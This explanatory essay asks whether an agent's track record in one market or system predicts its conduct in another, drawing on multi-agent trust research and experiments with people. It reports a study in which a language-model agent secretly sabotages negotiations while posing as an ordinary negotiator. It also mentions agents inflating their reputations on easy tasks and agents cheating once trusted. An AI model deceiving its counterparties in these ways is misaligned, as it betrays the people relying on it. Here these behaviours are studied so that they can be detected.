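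The method suited this market because the sellers followed their profiles exactly, so a contradiction was strong evidence of a change. In a market where couriers sometimes lose parcels, one accident could make a customer delete a useful history. If only one seller in ten changed, the customer would also delete what it knew about the other nine.

Customers rebuilt their trees after every wrong prediction, from a history that kept growing, and by the end a single negotiation took about 150 seconds. The version without content took more than 2,000 seconds because it was wrong more often and so rebuilt its trees more often. Serrano and colleagues chose this demanding setup deliberately. To reduce the time, they suggest limiting the amount of data, which would lower accuracy somewhat, or using algorithms that update a tree without rebuilding it.

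They also assume that witnesses are honest. A customer that receives a witness's entire tree can at least check it against its own past dealings before relying on it. That check is harder when the witness only answers questions. A dishonest witness could also give an accurate tree for most sellers and a false one for a seller that is its friend.

The agent being judged reports its own outcome under the car protocol, as it does with A2A's "completed" label. The simulated sellers reported their own failures, but a customer in a real market would need to label each conversation by what arrived rather than by the last message in the log.

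### Language models that read the record

Open-ended conversations between language-model agents lack the small, fixed list of properties that makes car sales easy to turn into features. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory of such agents' reliability, describes FIRE and similar models as relying mainly on statistics or rules over predefined categories of interaction. A language model can instead read the conversation and judge what matters in it.

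In some settings, recent models are good at identifying the most reliable of several peers from a history of interactions. In the tests reported in *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models did this more than 90% of the time on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the harder science questions of GPQA, frontier models such as DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini scored above 85%. However, a history of exam answers is mostly evidence of competence, since a peer can be wrong without breaking a promise.

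*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that depends more on intentions. Five language-model agents negotiate over a project with five issues, such as budget and location. They take turns proposing a complete deal for the others to vote on, and a deal needs the support of four of the five agents. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail, but it has to make its objections look like those of an ordinary negotiator. It can do all this without breaking any rules.

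The same agents then negotiate over a new project. They don't see the transcript of the earlier game, and carry over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others. The researchers compared three ways of producing this score:

- In the beta method, the model counts good and bad signs in the transcript, such as a compromise or an unexplained change of position. A formula based on the one by Jøsang and Ismail does the rest.
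- In the rubric method, the model calculates five measures from the votes and proposals and decides how to weight them. One is the share of close defeats in which an agent voted no. With five agents, a close defeat has exactly two rejections, so an agent that rejected four out of five such deals scores 0.8.
- In the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

The agents identified the saboteur within a few games. The best method varied by language model, but the beta method found the saboteur reliably in every condition. It sensibly uses the language model to interpret the conversation and a formula to do the arithmetic.

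Agents with accurate trust scores reached agreement about as often as agents without them, unless the researchers also told them how to use trust when proposing and voting. With those instructions, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Sarker and colleagues use the term "trust–agreement gap" for the agreements an agent loses by not making the best use of its scores.

More agreements are not always better, though. Without trust scores, GPT-5.4-Mini with its reasoning switched off reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in many of them it accepted terms worse than no deal.

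### Reading a learned model in another system

A decision tree from the car market would be useless in a market for translations. Translations have no maintenance cost, so the program could not trace a request through the tree. The definition of success would not apply either, because it consists of paths through the car protocol. Serrano and colleagues' system can learn from several protocols at once, but a regularity from one protocol helps with another only if the two share variables. Branches that name a seller also require the same seller to appear in both places under a recognisable identity.

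The move from Market A to Market B is more dangerous because all the variables match. Suppose a tree from Market A predicts success for a certain seller, camera and price, and has been right every time. A buyer in Market B can use the tree for the same seller, camera and price and will get the same prediction with the same confidence. The tree doesn't include the time of payment, so the buyer can't tell from it that the time has changed.

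Recording the time of payment would not solve the problem if all the cases came from Market A, where the operator always pays on delivery, because an algorithm cannot learn the effect of a feature that never varies. It would need cases from markets with both rules. Incongruence detection would eventually reveal the difference, but only after a buyer in Market B had paid and received nothing.

The trees have some protection against gaps within their own variables, but not against rules that the features leave out. The tree for the car market predicts success for seller 3 at a very high price, although it contains no such sale. Because no cases match, the prediction has a reliability of 0 and adds nothing to the seller's score.

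Language models could describe conduct in terms less tied to one protocol. "It shipped at the agreed price after the market price had risen" and "it was paid only on delivery" would both be informative to a buyer in Market B, but a trust score of 0.8 contains neither fact. In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues, only the score passed from one negotiation to the next, and the voting rules stayed the same although the projects changed.

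## Why a record from one system may fail to predict conduct in another

The claim that a record does not carry over from one system to another rests on a short argument:

1. What an agent does depends on its disposition, meaning what the agent itself contributes, and on the rules and incentives of the system.
2. An observer who watches the agent in one system cannot separate these influences.
3. The target system has different rules or incentives.
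4. The record therefore does not settle what the agent will do in the target system.

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that a seller's record in one system may not settle what the seller will do in another. The record can still improve a buyer's forecast. How much it helps depends on the two systems and on which one the seller is moving from.

### Forecasts across the two markets

In the earlier example, half the sellers are reliable and deliver 98% of their orders in both markets. The other half are opportunists, who deliver 96% in Market A and 40% in Market B. A buyer in Market B who knows nothing about a seller should therefore expect a 69% chance of delivery (0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40%). The table shows how different records change the forecast for each market.

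| Seller's record | Probability that the seller is reliable | Forecast of delivery in Market B | Forecast of delivery in Market A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 69% | 97% |
| Ten deliveries in Market A | 55% | 72% | 97% |
| One failure in Market A | 33% | 59% | 97% |
| Ten deliveries and one failure in Market A | 38% | 62% | 97% |
| Ten deliveries in Market B | Over 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| One failure in Market B | 3% | 42% | 96% |

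Ten deliveries in Market A raise the forecast for Market B only from 69% to 72%. A buyer who simply counts successes, as the beta estimate does, would expect delivery 92% of the time and so put the risk of losing its money at 8% instead of 28%. The count is even more misleading for a seller with ten deliveries and one failure. It gives 85%, but this seller is less likely to deliver in Market B than one with no record.

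A longer record from Market A raises the forecast for Market B slowly, to 97% after 223 deliveries without a failure. It rises only because opportunists are slightly less careful in Market A. If they also delivered 98% of their orders there, the forecast would stay at 69% however many deliveries the buyer saw.

A record from Market B predicts conduct in Market A much better than the reverse. After ten deliveries in Market B, a seller is about 98% likely to deliver in Market A, because a seller that ships when it has already been paid will almost certainly ship when it must deliver to get paid. This record helps a buyer in Market A only a little, since the payment rule there already makes a stranger 97% likely to deliver. It is most useful in another market where buyers pay in advance.

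### Disposition, system and interaction

Statisticians often break down an outcome that has two causes into separate contributions. For the delivery rate of a type of seller in a market, this gives

delivery rate = overall average + disposition + system + interaction

The four delivery rates in the example average 83%. Reliable sellers average 98% across the two markets and opportunists average 68%, which is 15 points above and below the overall average. The average is 97% in Market A and 69% in Market B, which is 14 points above and below it. If the effects of disposition and system simply added up, an opportunist in Market B would deliver 83 − 15 − 14 = 54% of its orders. It delivers 40%, and the 14-point difference is due to the interaction between disposition and system. A reliable seller in Market B delivers 14 points more than adding the two effects would give.

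The system term alone would not stop a record in one market from predicting conduct in another. Suppose Market B lowered every seller's delivery rate by 28 points, perhaps because its couriers were worse. A buyer who knew this could subtract 28 points from any forecast made for Market A. Reliable sellers and opportunists would still be only 2 points apart, so the buyer would hardly need to know which kind a seller was.

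A seller's record in Market A fails to predict its conduct in Market B because of the interaction between seller type and market. The types differ by only 2 points in Market A but by 58 points in Market B, so a buyer in Market B needs to know the seller's type, which conduct in Market A barely reveals. The same interaction does not harm predictions from Market B to Market A, because the types behave differently in Market B and almost alike in Market A.

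Interactions of this kind also occur within a single system. In the simulated car market of Serrano and colleagues, some sellers delivered cheap cars but not medium-priced ones. A buyer who switched from cheap cars to medium-priced ones therefore could not rely on those sellers' records, even though the market and protocol were the same.

Conduct also doesn't always depend on both disposition and system. A program might ship every order by a fixed routine, regardless of payment, so its record in one market would fully predict its deliveries in another. But its ten deliveries in Market A would look like any other seller's, so the buyer would have to learn about the routine some other way. At the opposite extreme, if the system regiments a rule, the observer can predict compliance from the rule without a record.

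### Variation within the source system

If enforcement varies within the source system, an observer can partly separate an agent's disposition from the system's effect on its conduct. Suppose buyers in Market A pay sellers directly whenever its payment service breaks down. If opportunists deliver only 40% of these prepaid orders, as in Market B, each prepaid delivery is strong evidence of reliability. If one of a seller's ten deliveries was prepaid, the seller's forecast delivery rate in Market B rises from 72% to 83%, and if two were, it rises to 91%.

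This works only if the seller knew it already had the money, since otherwise it faced no temptation. The record must also show which orders were prepaid, not just that ten orders succeeded.

The reason for the variation also matters. An unpredictable breakdown exposes all kinds of orders to the weaker rule. But if Market A dropped its protection only for orders below 5, every prepaid delivery would be small, and a seller waiting to cheat on a large order would have the same record as a reliable one. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a related problem, in which an agent inflates its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

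Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that when agents meet without shared governance, an adversary can easily manipulate behavioural evidence, so the safest policy is to treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. That policy is sensible when a single betrayal would be disastrous. But behaviour can still be informative, since cheating on even a few prepaid orders would expose an opportunist.

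### How much the target system differs

Two systems with different rules may still put an agent in many of the same situations. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove results about how much this overlap helps predict the agent's conduct. They assume that an observer knows the agent's goal and has seen its choices and their results in one environment. They also assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its choices are accurate in that environment. The observer does not know the agent's world model, which represents what causes what and so determines what the agent expects elsewhere.

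Bellot and colleagues' main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. In the data, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. An observer wants to predict which one the AI will choose for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the data exactly. Under one, fixing the blood pressure makes treatment 1 work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. Under the other, treatment 0 works for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. The AI's past behaviour does not show which model it uses, so the observer cannot tell which treatment it will prefer.

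Past data still narrow the possibilities. In the example, 40% of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points, to treatment 1's advantage across the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that blood pressure, so they could raise or lower this advantage by up to 60 points. The observer can conclude only that the AI expects treatment 1's success rate to be between 40 points lower and 80 points higher than treatment 0's.

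If more of the observed patients had already had that blood pressure, the range would be narrower. Let p be their share, and suppose the success rates among them stay the same. Treatment 1's advantage is then at least

0.5p − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is more than two thirds. Beyond that point, the observer can rule out treatment 0. The difference between source and target is therefore a matter of degree, and what counts is how often the source system already contained the target's conditions. For the seller, this means how often buyers in Market A paid in advance.

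Bellot and colleagues also prove that observing an agent in several environments gives tighter limits on what it may do in a new one. If the agent knows that something has changed, but neither it nor the observer knows what, the observer cannot rule out any choice. Some information about the new environment can make prediction possible. A buyer should therefore find out how two markets' rules differ before dismissing a record.

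The theorems concern what an observer can rule out with certainty, and a choice it can't rule out may still be very unlikely. After a seller makes ten deliveries in Market A, the buyer in Market B can't rule out that the seller will fail to deliver, but it can estimate the probability of failure at 28% if it assumes delivery rates for each type of seller.

The theorems also rely on some assumptions that favor the observer. They assume the data cover every choice the agent could make, including inferior ones it tried while exploring, whereas a seller with a perfect record has never shown what happens when it doesn't ship. They also assume the observer knows what the agent wants. The limits no longer hold without some link between the results the observer sees and the agent's real goal.

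Even if an agent stays in the same system, that system can change so much that it is effectively a different one. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes an evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of other booking agents. Six months later, dozens may be competing for scarce slots, and the agent faces conditions that the evaluation did not cover. A recent record from another market with similar rules may then predict the agent's conduct better than an old record from the same market.

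### The value of future business

Markets differ in other incentives besides payment rules. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either preserve its reputation, and the business this attracts, or cheat once for a large gain and start again from a worse position. A simpler version of this choice shows how the same seller can be honest in one market and cheat in another.

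Suppose a seller earns 10 on each later deal and could gain 50 by cheating now, after which nobody would deal with it again. If it stays honest, each deal leads to another with probability δ. Its expected earnings from later deals are

10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ)

A seller that cares only about money forgoes the 50 from cheating if its later deals are worth at least that much. They are worth 90 when δ is 0.9, so it stays honest, but only 40 when δ is 0.8, so it cheats. The break-even value of δ is 5/6, or about 0.83.

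A record from a market with prepayment can therefore also mislead. If sellers in Market B expected enough repeat orders, opportunists there would deliver far more than 40% of the time, so ten deliveries would be weaker evidence of reliability. An opportunist that then moved to another prepaid market with few repeat customers might start cheating immediately, even though its program and the payment rule were the same.

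A seller that can return under a new name loses less by cheating. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a newcomer earns nothing on its first k deals while it builds a record, then 10 on each deal as before. The returning seller's later deals are worth 90 × 0.9^k, so cheating costs it

90 × (1 − 0.9^k)

With seven unprofitable deals, this loss is about 47, so a gain of 50 makes cheating worthwhile. With eight, the loss is about 51, so the seller does better to stay honest. If the newcomer can earn full profits at once, the threat of losing its reputation does not deter cheating.

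In the model by Gatta and colleagues, a better and longer record attracts more business, which also gives the agent more to gain by cheating. Suppose buyers in a new market trust a seller's record enough to prepay for an order on which the seller could gain 120 by cheating. Future business worth 90 would no longer deter the seller, even with δ at 0.9. The record might have correctly predicted the seller's conduct on small orders, but by relying on it, the buyers created a larger temptation than any the record covered.

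### Linking, interpreting and predicting

To use a record from another system, a buyer has to link it to the agent, understand what it means, and decide whether it predicts conduct under the new system's rules. Any of these steps can fail.

A buyer cannot rely on a record from another market if it cannot confirm that the seller earned it. A dishonest seller may hide an old identity, while an honest one may be unable to prove that an account elsewhere belongs to it. If sellers can easily take new names, those with bad records will tend to arrive as newcomers and those with good records will try to bring them along, so having no record is itself a bad sign. Sometimes no record exists. According to *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025), most current systems of AI agents treat each interaction separately and keep no lasting memory of how an agent performed.

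Interpretation fails when the buyer has the right record but misreads its terms. Reid and colleagues point out that organisations sharing a message format can mean different things by a word such as "deadline". Suppose "delivered" means in Market A that a courier scanned the parcel, and in Market B that the buyer received a working camera. Ten deliveries in Market A then do not show that ten buyers received working cameras. The buyer can avoid this problem if it has the original messages and shipping data and can apply its own definition of success, as in the system by Serrano and colleagues. If it has only a score, it has to rely on the source system's definition.

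A buyer can link and interpret the record correctly and still predict the seller's conduct wrongly. The seller from Market A did deliver ten working cameras, but under a rule that made delivery profitable for almost everyone.

Gatta and colleagues describe current standards for AI agents on blockchains that roughly correspond to the payment rules of Markets A and B. ERC-8183 defines an escrow in which a client deposits money for a task and an evaluator decides whether it goes to the agent or back to the client. x402, which is closer to Market B, lets a program pay for data or computing as part of an ordinary web request. An agent can use both while building a single reputation under ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and publishing feedback about them. A reader cannot tell from the ERC-8004 score which payment arrangement applied.

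ERC-8004 also allows a rare comparison of the same agents' records across systems, because each blockchain has its own registry. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to May 2026. For the 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). For the 28 agents with feedback on both Ethereum and Base, the correlation was 0.14. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The study concludes that reputations do not transfer between the blockchains.

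The result is good evidence that a buyer should not copy a score from one registry to another. It is poor evidence that the agents themselves behaved differently, because linking and interpretation may both have failed:

- Agents declare their own registrations on other blockchains, and nobody verifies these links.
- The standard sets no common scale. Some reviewers on Ethereum who used the label "review" seem to have scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, so a score of 4 could be excellent or terrible.
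- The study attributes 96% of the feedback on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base to reviewers that appear to be coordinated fake accounts.
- At least 98% of feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

Nearly all the agents in the larger comparison also scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain. When scores barely differ, a correlation is little evidence of whether agents that do better in one place also do better in the other. To test whether conduct transfers, researchers would need verified identities, comparable outcomes and systems whose rules are known to differ.

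### When an agent is still the same agent

The example so far assumes that the sellers in Market A and Market B are the same program with the same owner, but parts of an agent can change while its name stays the same. Reid and colleagues describe an agent based on a language model as a combination of the model, a "harness" that turns the model's output into actions and feeds back the results, and a "scaffold" that supplies tools, memory and other services. The agent also has instructions and an owner, and any of these may influence whether it keeps its commitments.

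The buyer has to ask whether the parts that produced the past conduct are still in place. This doesn't require deciding in general how much an agent can change before it becomes a different one.

| What changed | What the old record may still support | What becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The owner's incentives, stock and delivery arrangements | How the agent interprets terms and responds to opportunities to cheat |
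| The harness or scaffold | The owner's incentives and the model's general abilities | Which actions the agent can take, and whether it remembers its commitments |
| The instructions | The agent's technical competence | Its goals and its willingness to keep costly promises |
| The owner | The program's technical competence, if the new owner leaves it alone | Motives, stock, and whether anyone will honour earlier promises |

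When an agent moves to a new system, evidence of its competence tends to lose less of its value than evidence of its intentions. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability to do something from its propensity to do it under particular conditions, and note that an evaluator who is less certain about those conditions has to rely more on capability. Moving the agent to a new system creates similar uncertainty.

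The identity that a system records may stay the same when the parts of the agent that affect its conduct change. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also replace the file that describes the agent. A transfer leaves a public trace, but an operator can put a new model behind the same web address without leaving a trace.

A buyer can allow for this uncertainty. Suppose a seller has made ten deliveries in Market B and now offers goods in another market with the same payment rule and delivery rates. If nothing has changed, the forecast chance of delivery is 98%. If there is a 30% chance that a new owner has taken over, and new owners are like other sellers on average, the forecast falls to 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 69%, or 89%. But good reputations especially attract opportunists, who can buy and exploit them, and if only opportunists buy them,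 the forecast is 81%.

A record can also help predict the conduct of an agent that did not produce it. If one company runs two sellers under different names but with the same model, software and instructions, the conduct of one is evidence about the other. Agents that different companies build on the same commercial model share only the model. They may misread an order in the same way, but one company's deliveries are weak evidence of whether another company has told its agent to ship goods after taking payment.

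## Experiments with people when the rules change

The delivery rates for Market A and Market B are invented, but researchers have run experiments in which real people deal with each other under one set of rules and then another. Most of these experiments start with some kind of enforcement and then remove it. The earlier rounds can then be a poor guide to how people will behave later, either because observers learned little about their partners while enforcement lasted or because enforcement changed how the partners behave.

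### What partners learn under a binding contract

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied what observers learn in an experiment from 2002, which the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes. One person received 8 dollars and could keep it or hand it to a second person, which tripled it to 24. The second person could then split the money equally or keep 20 and leave the first person 4. If p is the probability of an equal split, a first mover who cares only about money should hand it over when

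12p + 4(1 − p) > 8

which means when p is more than one half.

The game lasted four rounds. The experimenters told some first movers that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and after two rounds told them the partner had now rejected it. Every first mover handed over the money while the contract applied, but only about 40% did afterwards. Among people who played without contracts, about 86% handed it over at the start, and this share did not fall in the third round.

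Malhotra and Murnighan conclude that a binding contract keeps people from treating cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. The discounting described earlier does not fully explain such a large drop. Someone who learned nothing from two rounds under contract should trust a partner about as much as a stranger would, and 86% of strangers handed over the money. Perhaps the participants discounted too much and counted the contract against their partners. They may also have taken the rejection of the contract as a warning, which would be reasonable, since a partner who plans to keep the money has more reason to refuse a contract. The 40% figure therefore mixes the effect of past enforcement with the effect of the rejection.

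Kuwabara (2015), in *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, removed contracts without anyone rejecting them. In one experiment, 101 students acted as clients in an online market and could hire an agent for up to 10 hours, at 1 point per hour. Good service returned 3 points per hour and poor service half a point. The agents were programs that always gave good service, though Kuwabara presented them as people. In the contract group, an agent that gave poor service would have faced a 90% chance of a 10-point penalty. After eight rounds, Kuwabara told the students that their market had run out of agents and moved them to a market without enforcement for three more rounds.

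Students in the contract group hired agents for nearly all the available hours while the contracts lasted. When the contracts ended, after eight good results, these students trusted agents less than a group that had never had any enforcement. Their trust was even lower than that group's had been in its first three rounds, when it had no experience.

The students were judging new agents in a new market, so the experiment measured their trust in strangers. The buyer in Market B, however, has a record from Market A of the seller it is about to pay. Still, the result suggests that human buyers who are used to Market A's protection may be too suspicious when they first trade without it.

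### When enforcement changes the person observed

An experiment on whether contracts change the conduct of the people they bind has to measure what trusted people do. Brent Simpson and Kimmo Eriksson did this in 2009 with an investment game, in which a sender gives some money to a receiver, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. They exposed people to enforcement and then removed it. Receivers already know how much the sender has entrusted to them, so a change in how much they return is hard to explain by what they have learned about senders. Kuwabara cites the experiment as evidence that contracts weaken people's own motives for cooperating.

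The difference from Malhotra and Murnighan's experiment matters to anyone judging a seller by its record. If contracts only hide a seller's character, it will behave after they end as it would have without them. But if contracts also weaken its motives to behave well, it may then behave worse than an identical seller that never worked under one.

Kuwabara tested this with 83 students who acted as agents for simulated clients. An hour of good work earned the agent 1 point and an hour of poor work earned 3. One group worked under a contract that gave each hour of poor work a 90% chance of a 4-point penalty, so poor work lost the agent 0.6 points on average. A second group worked for the same client throughout. In a third group, clients rated their agents and often dropped those with a bad rating. A fourth group had no enforcement. After 20 rounds, all the agents worked three more rounds with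 new clients and no enforcement.

The table compares each group with the one that never had enforcement. It covers both the clients and the agents.

| Earlier enforcement | Clients' trust after it ended | Agents' good work after it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Lower | Somewhat lower, but not statistically significant (p = 0.078) |
| Same partner throughout | About the same | About the same |
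| Ratings | Higher, by about 1.6 hours out of 10 | Higher |

Almost all the work that agents did under contract was good for 20 rounds. An observer who expected this to continue would have been badly wrong, and would have made a better prediction from the average for agents who had never faced a contract. The evidence that contracts made these agents worse is weaker, because the difference missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the contract group had only 18 members.

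The apparent benefit of ratings is also uncertain, because it disappears if the comparison uses the first three rounds of the group without enforcement instead of the last three. Kuwabara cautiously concludes that ratings may not make people more trustworthy than no enforcement does, but that good conduct falls less when ratings end than when contracts end.

One possible explanation is that the contract group faced a bigger change when enforcement ended. Kuwabara therefore ran another pair of experiments, with 62 and 58 participants, in which the contract worked only 50% of the time, so poor work earned an average of 1 point per hour, the same as good work. People under this weaker contract behaved about as well as people under ratings while enforcement lasted, but less well once it ended (p = 0.046). If that result holds up, two agents with equally good records can go on to behave differently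 because their records came from different kinds of enforcement.

An earlier experiment by Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck found no lasting benefit from ratings. Trust and trustworthiness both fell to the level of a group that had never had a reputation system. Kuwabara points out that their participants dealt with real people, who rarely cooperated more than half the time, and that their system showed only one previous round. Kuwabara's simulated clients and agents were unusually cooperative, so his results may not apply to markets where cheating is common.

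Kuwabara also compared eBay users' ratings with their conduct in an investment game. He recruited 475 users, excluded 62 whose information was missing or wrong, and had the rest play. Some reported their ratings and thought about how they had earned them before playing, while others played first. The number of positive ratings predicted how much receivers returned only among those who had reported their ratings before playing.

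Kuwabara interprets this as evidence that thinking about a good reputation leads people to see themselves as trustworthy. The group that played first is more informative for an observer because its members had not been reminded of their ratings. In that group, ratings did not help predict what people returned. But the group had only 96 receivers, and the number of positive ratings partly measures how often someone trades. eBay users also had access to escrow and card protection, so some of their ratings may come from sales that resembled those in Market A.

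### Trust while constraints remain in force

Robbins (2016), in *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, disputes the view that contracts and regulations generally undermine trust. He ran two survey experiments, in which 1,388 people rated car mechanics and 1,419 rated students on a group project. Each participant read 10 short descriptions with randomly chosen details, such as the person's reputation and whether there was a contract, and rated their trust in the person described from 0 to 10.

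A binding contract raised trust in the mechanic by 0.6 points and in the student by 0.4. Regulations backed by fines raised it by about 0.75 and 0.56, respectively. A non-binding contract, such as a handshake, did not change trust in the mechanic and raised trust in the student by 0.1.

Participants also reported whether each rating reflected the situation or the person. For mechanics, fines raised trust by 1.4 points when participants attributed their rating entirely to the situation, but by only 0.3 when they attributed it entirely to the mechanic. Robbins argues that a constraint raises trust to the extent that people see it as the reason for good conduct. But he did not assign these explanations at random, and participants gave them after rating their trust. He acknowledges that he cannot determine from the statistics whether the explanation influenced the effect of the constraint or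 the level of trust influenced the explanation.

These results do not contradict the experiments that removed enforcement, because Robbins's contracts and fines were still in force when people gave their ratings. Much of what he measured is assurance in the sense used earlier.

People may also underestimate unenforceable agreements. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2011) let participants make simple contracts before playing one of four games. The most effective contract always included an unenforceable handshake agreement to take the action that was best for both sides. Kessler and Leider argue that such an agreement sets a norm that people dislike departing from. If so, a promise can change conduct without a penalty. Whether someone kept such a promise should also reveal more about their intentions than whether they kept a binding contract, because they were free to break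 the promise.

### Costly rule-following and conduct in other games

The best evidence that something carries over between systems comes from experiments that first measure whether people follow a rule that costs them money. In *Norms Make Preferences Social*, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) had 600 participants walk a stick figure past five red traffic lights on a screen. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on at any time. They started with 8 euros and lost 8 cents per second, so someone who ignored the lights finished with about 6 euros and someone who waited at all of them finished with about 4. The instructions read, "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green." Breaking the rule carried no penalty and affected nobody else.

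Participants then played a game that had nothing to do with traffic lights. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov expected those who had waited longer to follow the norms of that game more closely. Their model gives each person a sensitivity to norms, φ, which stays the same from one situation to the next. Suppose someone can divide 2 euros with a stranger, and the norm is to keep 1. If the discomfort of breaking the norm grows with the square of the departure from it, someone who keeps x gets

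U = x − φ(x − 1)²

This is largest at x = 1 + 1/(2φ), capped at 2. A person with a φ of 5 keeps 1.10, one with a φ of 1 keeps 1.50, and anyone with a φ of 0.5 or less keeps everything.

Now suppose the person has earned the money and the norm is to keep all of it. Everyone then keeps 2 euros, whatever their φ, so an observer who saw only this situation would learn nothing about φ. Someone with the same sensitivity φ can act differently in the two situations because the norms differ. To predict conduct from φ, an observer also has to know the norm in the target system.

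The results support the model in part:

- In the dictator game, where one person simply divides money with another, 134 people took part. Those who had waited at the lights gave more.
- In the ultimatum game, with 138 people, the recipient could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Rule-followers demanded higher offers but did not make higher ones.
- In the trust game, which is an investment game, there were 96 people. Rule-followers returned a larger share of what they received, but they did not send more.
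- In the public goods game, four people repeatedly chose how much to put into a shared fund. Each token put in paid half a token to every member, so the group gained but the contributor lost. Groups of rule-followers kept contributing, while contributions in groups of rule-breakers quickly declined.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov grouped participants in the public goods game by how long they had waited at the lights, putting those who waited longest together, without telling them. When groups were formed at random instead, a person's waiting time no longer predicted their contributions. This is likely because rule-followers follow a norm of contributing as long as others do, so they stop when they are grouped with people who don't. To predict how a rule-follower will act in a new group from their record, an observer would therefore also need to know who else is in the group.

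The trust game is the closest to Market B, because the receiver already has the money when it decides what to return. But Kimbrough and Vostroknutov sorted all the groups in that game too, so the result does not show whether rule-followers would be equally generous in mixed groups. The traffic-light task and the games also took place in one session in one laboratory, which is a much smaller change than a move between markets. Participants knew that another part would follow, so some may have waited at the lights to make a good impression. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov argue that this would only have made the task less informative, and so made the links they found harder to detect.

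### How many people follow a rule for its own sake

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) simplified the task to a single light and ran it online as part of a project with 14,034 participants. About 70% waited when they were asked nothing about the payoffs, and 58% when they first had to answer questions about what they would lose by waiting. In a version with no traffic light, only a grey area and a cross, 60% waited.

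Other experiments found rule-following rates similar to the 62.5% in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's study: 60% among students in Nottingham, 53% among young people in Berlin and 55% in a Swedish sample. In a different task, where the rule was to put balls in the less profitable of two buckets, the average across five countries was 56%. When the same people did this task again a month later, their individual tendencies to follow the rule were stable. These studies replicate the finding that many people follow costly, pointless rules, but they do not repeat Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's tests of whether rule-followers behave differently in other games. Gächter and colleagues do cite separate evidence that rule-followers are more likely to cooperate when others do.

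Much of this rule-following depends on what other people do, even though participants act alone. Gächter and colleagues asked some participants what they would do if various shares of others followed the rule. On average, 28.5% said they would follow it if hardly anyone else did, compared with 56% if nearly everyone did. In another experiment, 77% of those who saw no one else perform the task followed the rule, compared with 55% of those who watched six others break it. The effect lasted into a later round that participants completed alone, in which someone who had seen only violations was an estimated 12 or so percentage points more likely to break the rule than someone who had seen none. A person's record can therefore reflect how others behaved in the source system, and some of that influence may persist when the person moves to another system.

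Gächter and colleagues also measured the effect of consequences and penalties in a set of experiments with 4,045 people:

| Condition | Share who followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Breaking the rule has no consequences | 55% |
| Breaking it cancels a 1-dollar donation to charity | 61% |
| The same, with a 10% chance of losing all earnings | 62% |
| The same, with a 90% chance of losing all earnings | 78% |

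These figures give a rough idea of how well a record from a strictly enforced system predicts behavior without a penalty. Suppose an observer knows that someone followed the rule under the 90% penalty, and wants to predict whether they would follow it with the donation still at stake but no penalty. If the groups were alike, at most 61 of every 78 people who complied under the penalty would comply without it, or about 79%. The forecast for someone with no record is 61%. The record helps, but it still leaves at least a 21% chance of a violation.

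The same data show that compliance is weaker evidence of character when a rule is enforced. Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 27% of people in the condition without consequences would follow the rule whatever others did or thought. If these people comply in every condition, they make up 49% of those who comply without consequences, but only 35% of those who comply under the 90% penalty. The likelihood ratio for compliance as evidence that someone is such an unconditional rule-follower is about 2.6 without consequences and 1.4 under the penalty.

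Each condition in these experiments used different people, so nobody had a penalty and then lost it. Kuwabara's results with contracts suggest that people who have worked under a penalty may behave a little worse afterwards than people who never faced one, so the true figure for someone leaving an enforced system may be lower than 79%.

### From people to software

The experiments that removed enforcement and the experiments on costly rules seem to conflict, but they observed different conduct. Under Kuwabara's stricter contract, good work paid better than poor work, so almost everyone did it, and their records were of little use in predicting what they would do later. At the traffic lights, waiting meant giving up money, and those who waited behaved differently in some unrelated games. Together, the results support using a record to predict conduct in a new system when it shows someone complying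 against their own interest, and adjusting the prediction for the new system's norms and other participants.

The part of this conclusion that depends on incentives should also apply to software, because a payment rule can make delivery profitable for a program as easily as for a person.

The psychological findings are less likely to hold for programs. Kuwabara suggests that people under contract come to see themselves as less trustworthy, though he did not measure this directly. A seller program with fixed code and no memory of its sales has no self-image to revise, so Market A's payment rule would not change it. A program that learns from its results could change for another reason. If it has only been paid on delivery, it has no experience of keeping a prepayment without delivering, and its owner may not know what it will do when it first can.

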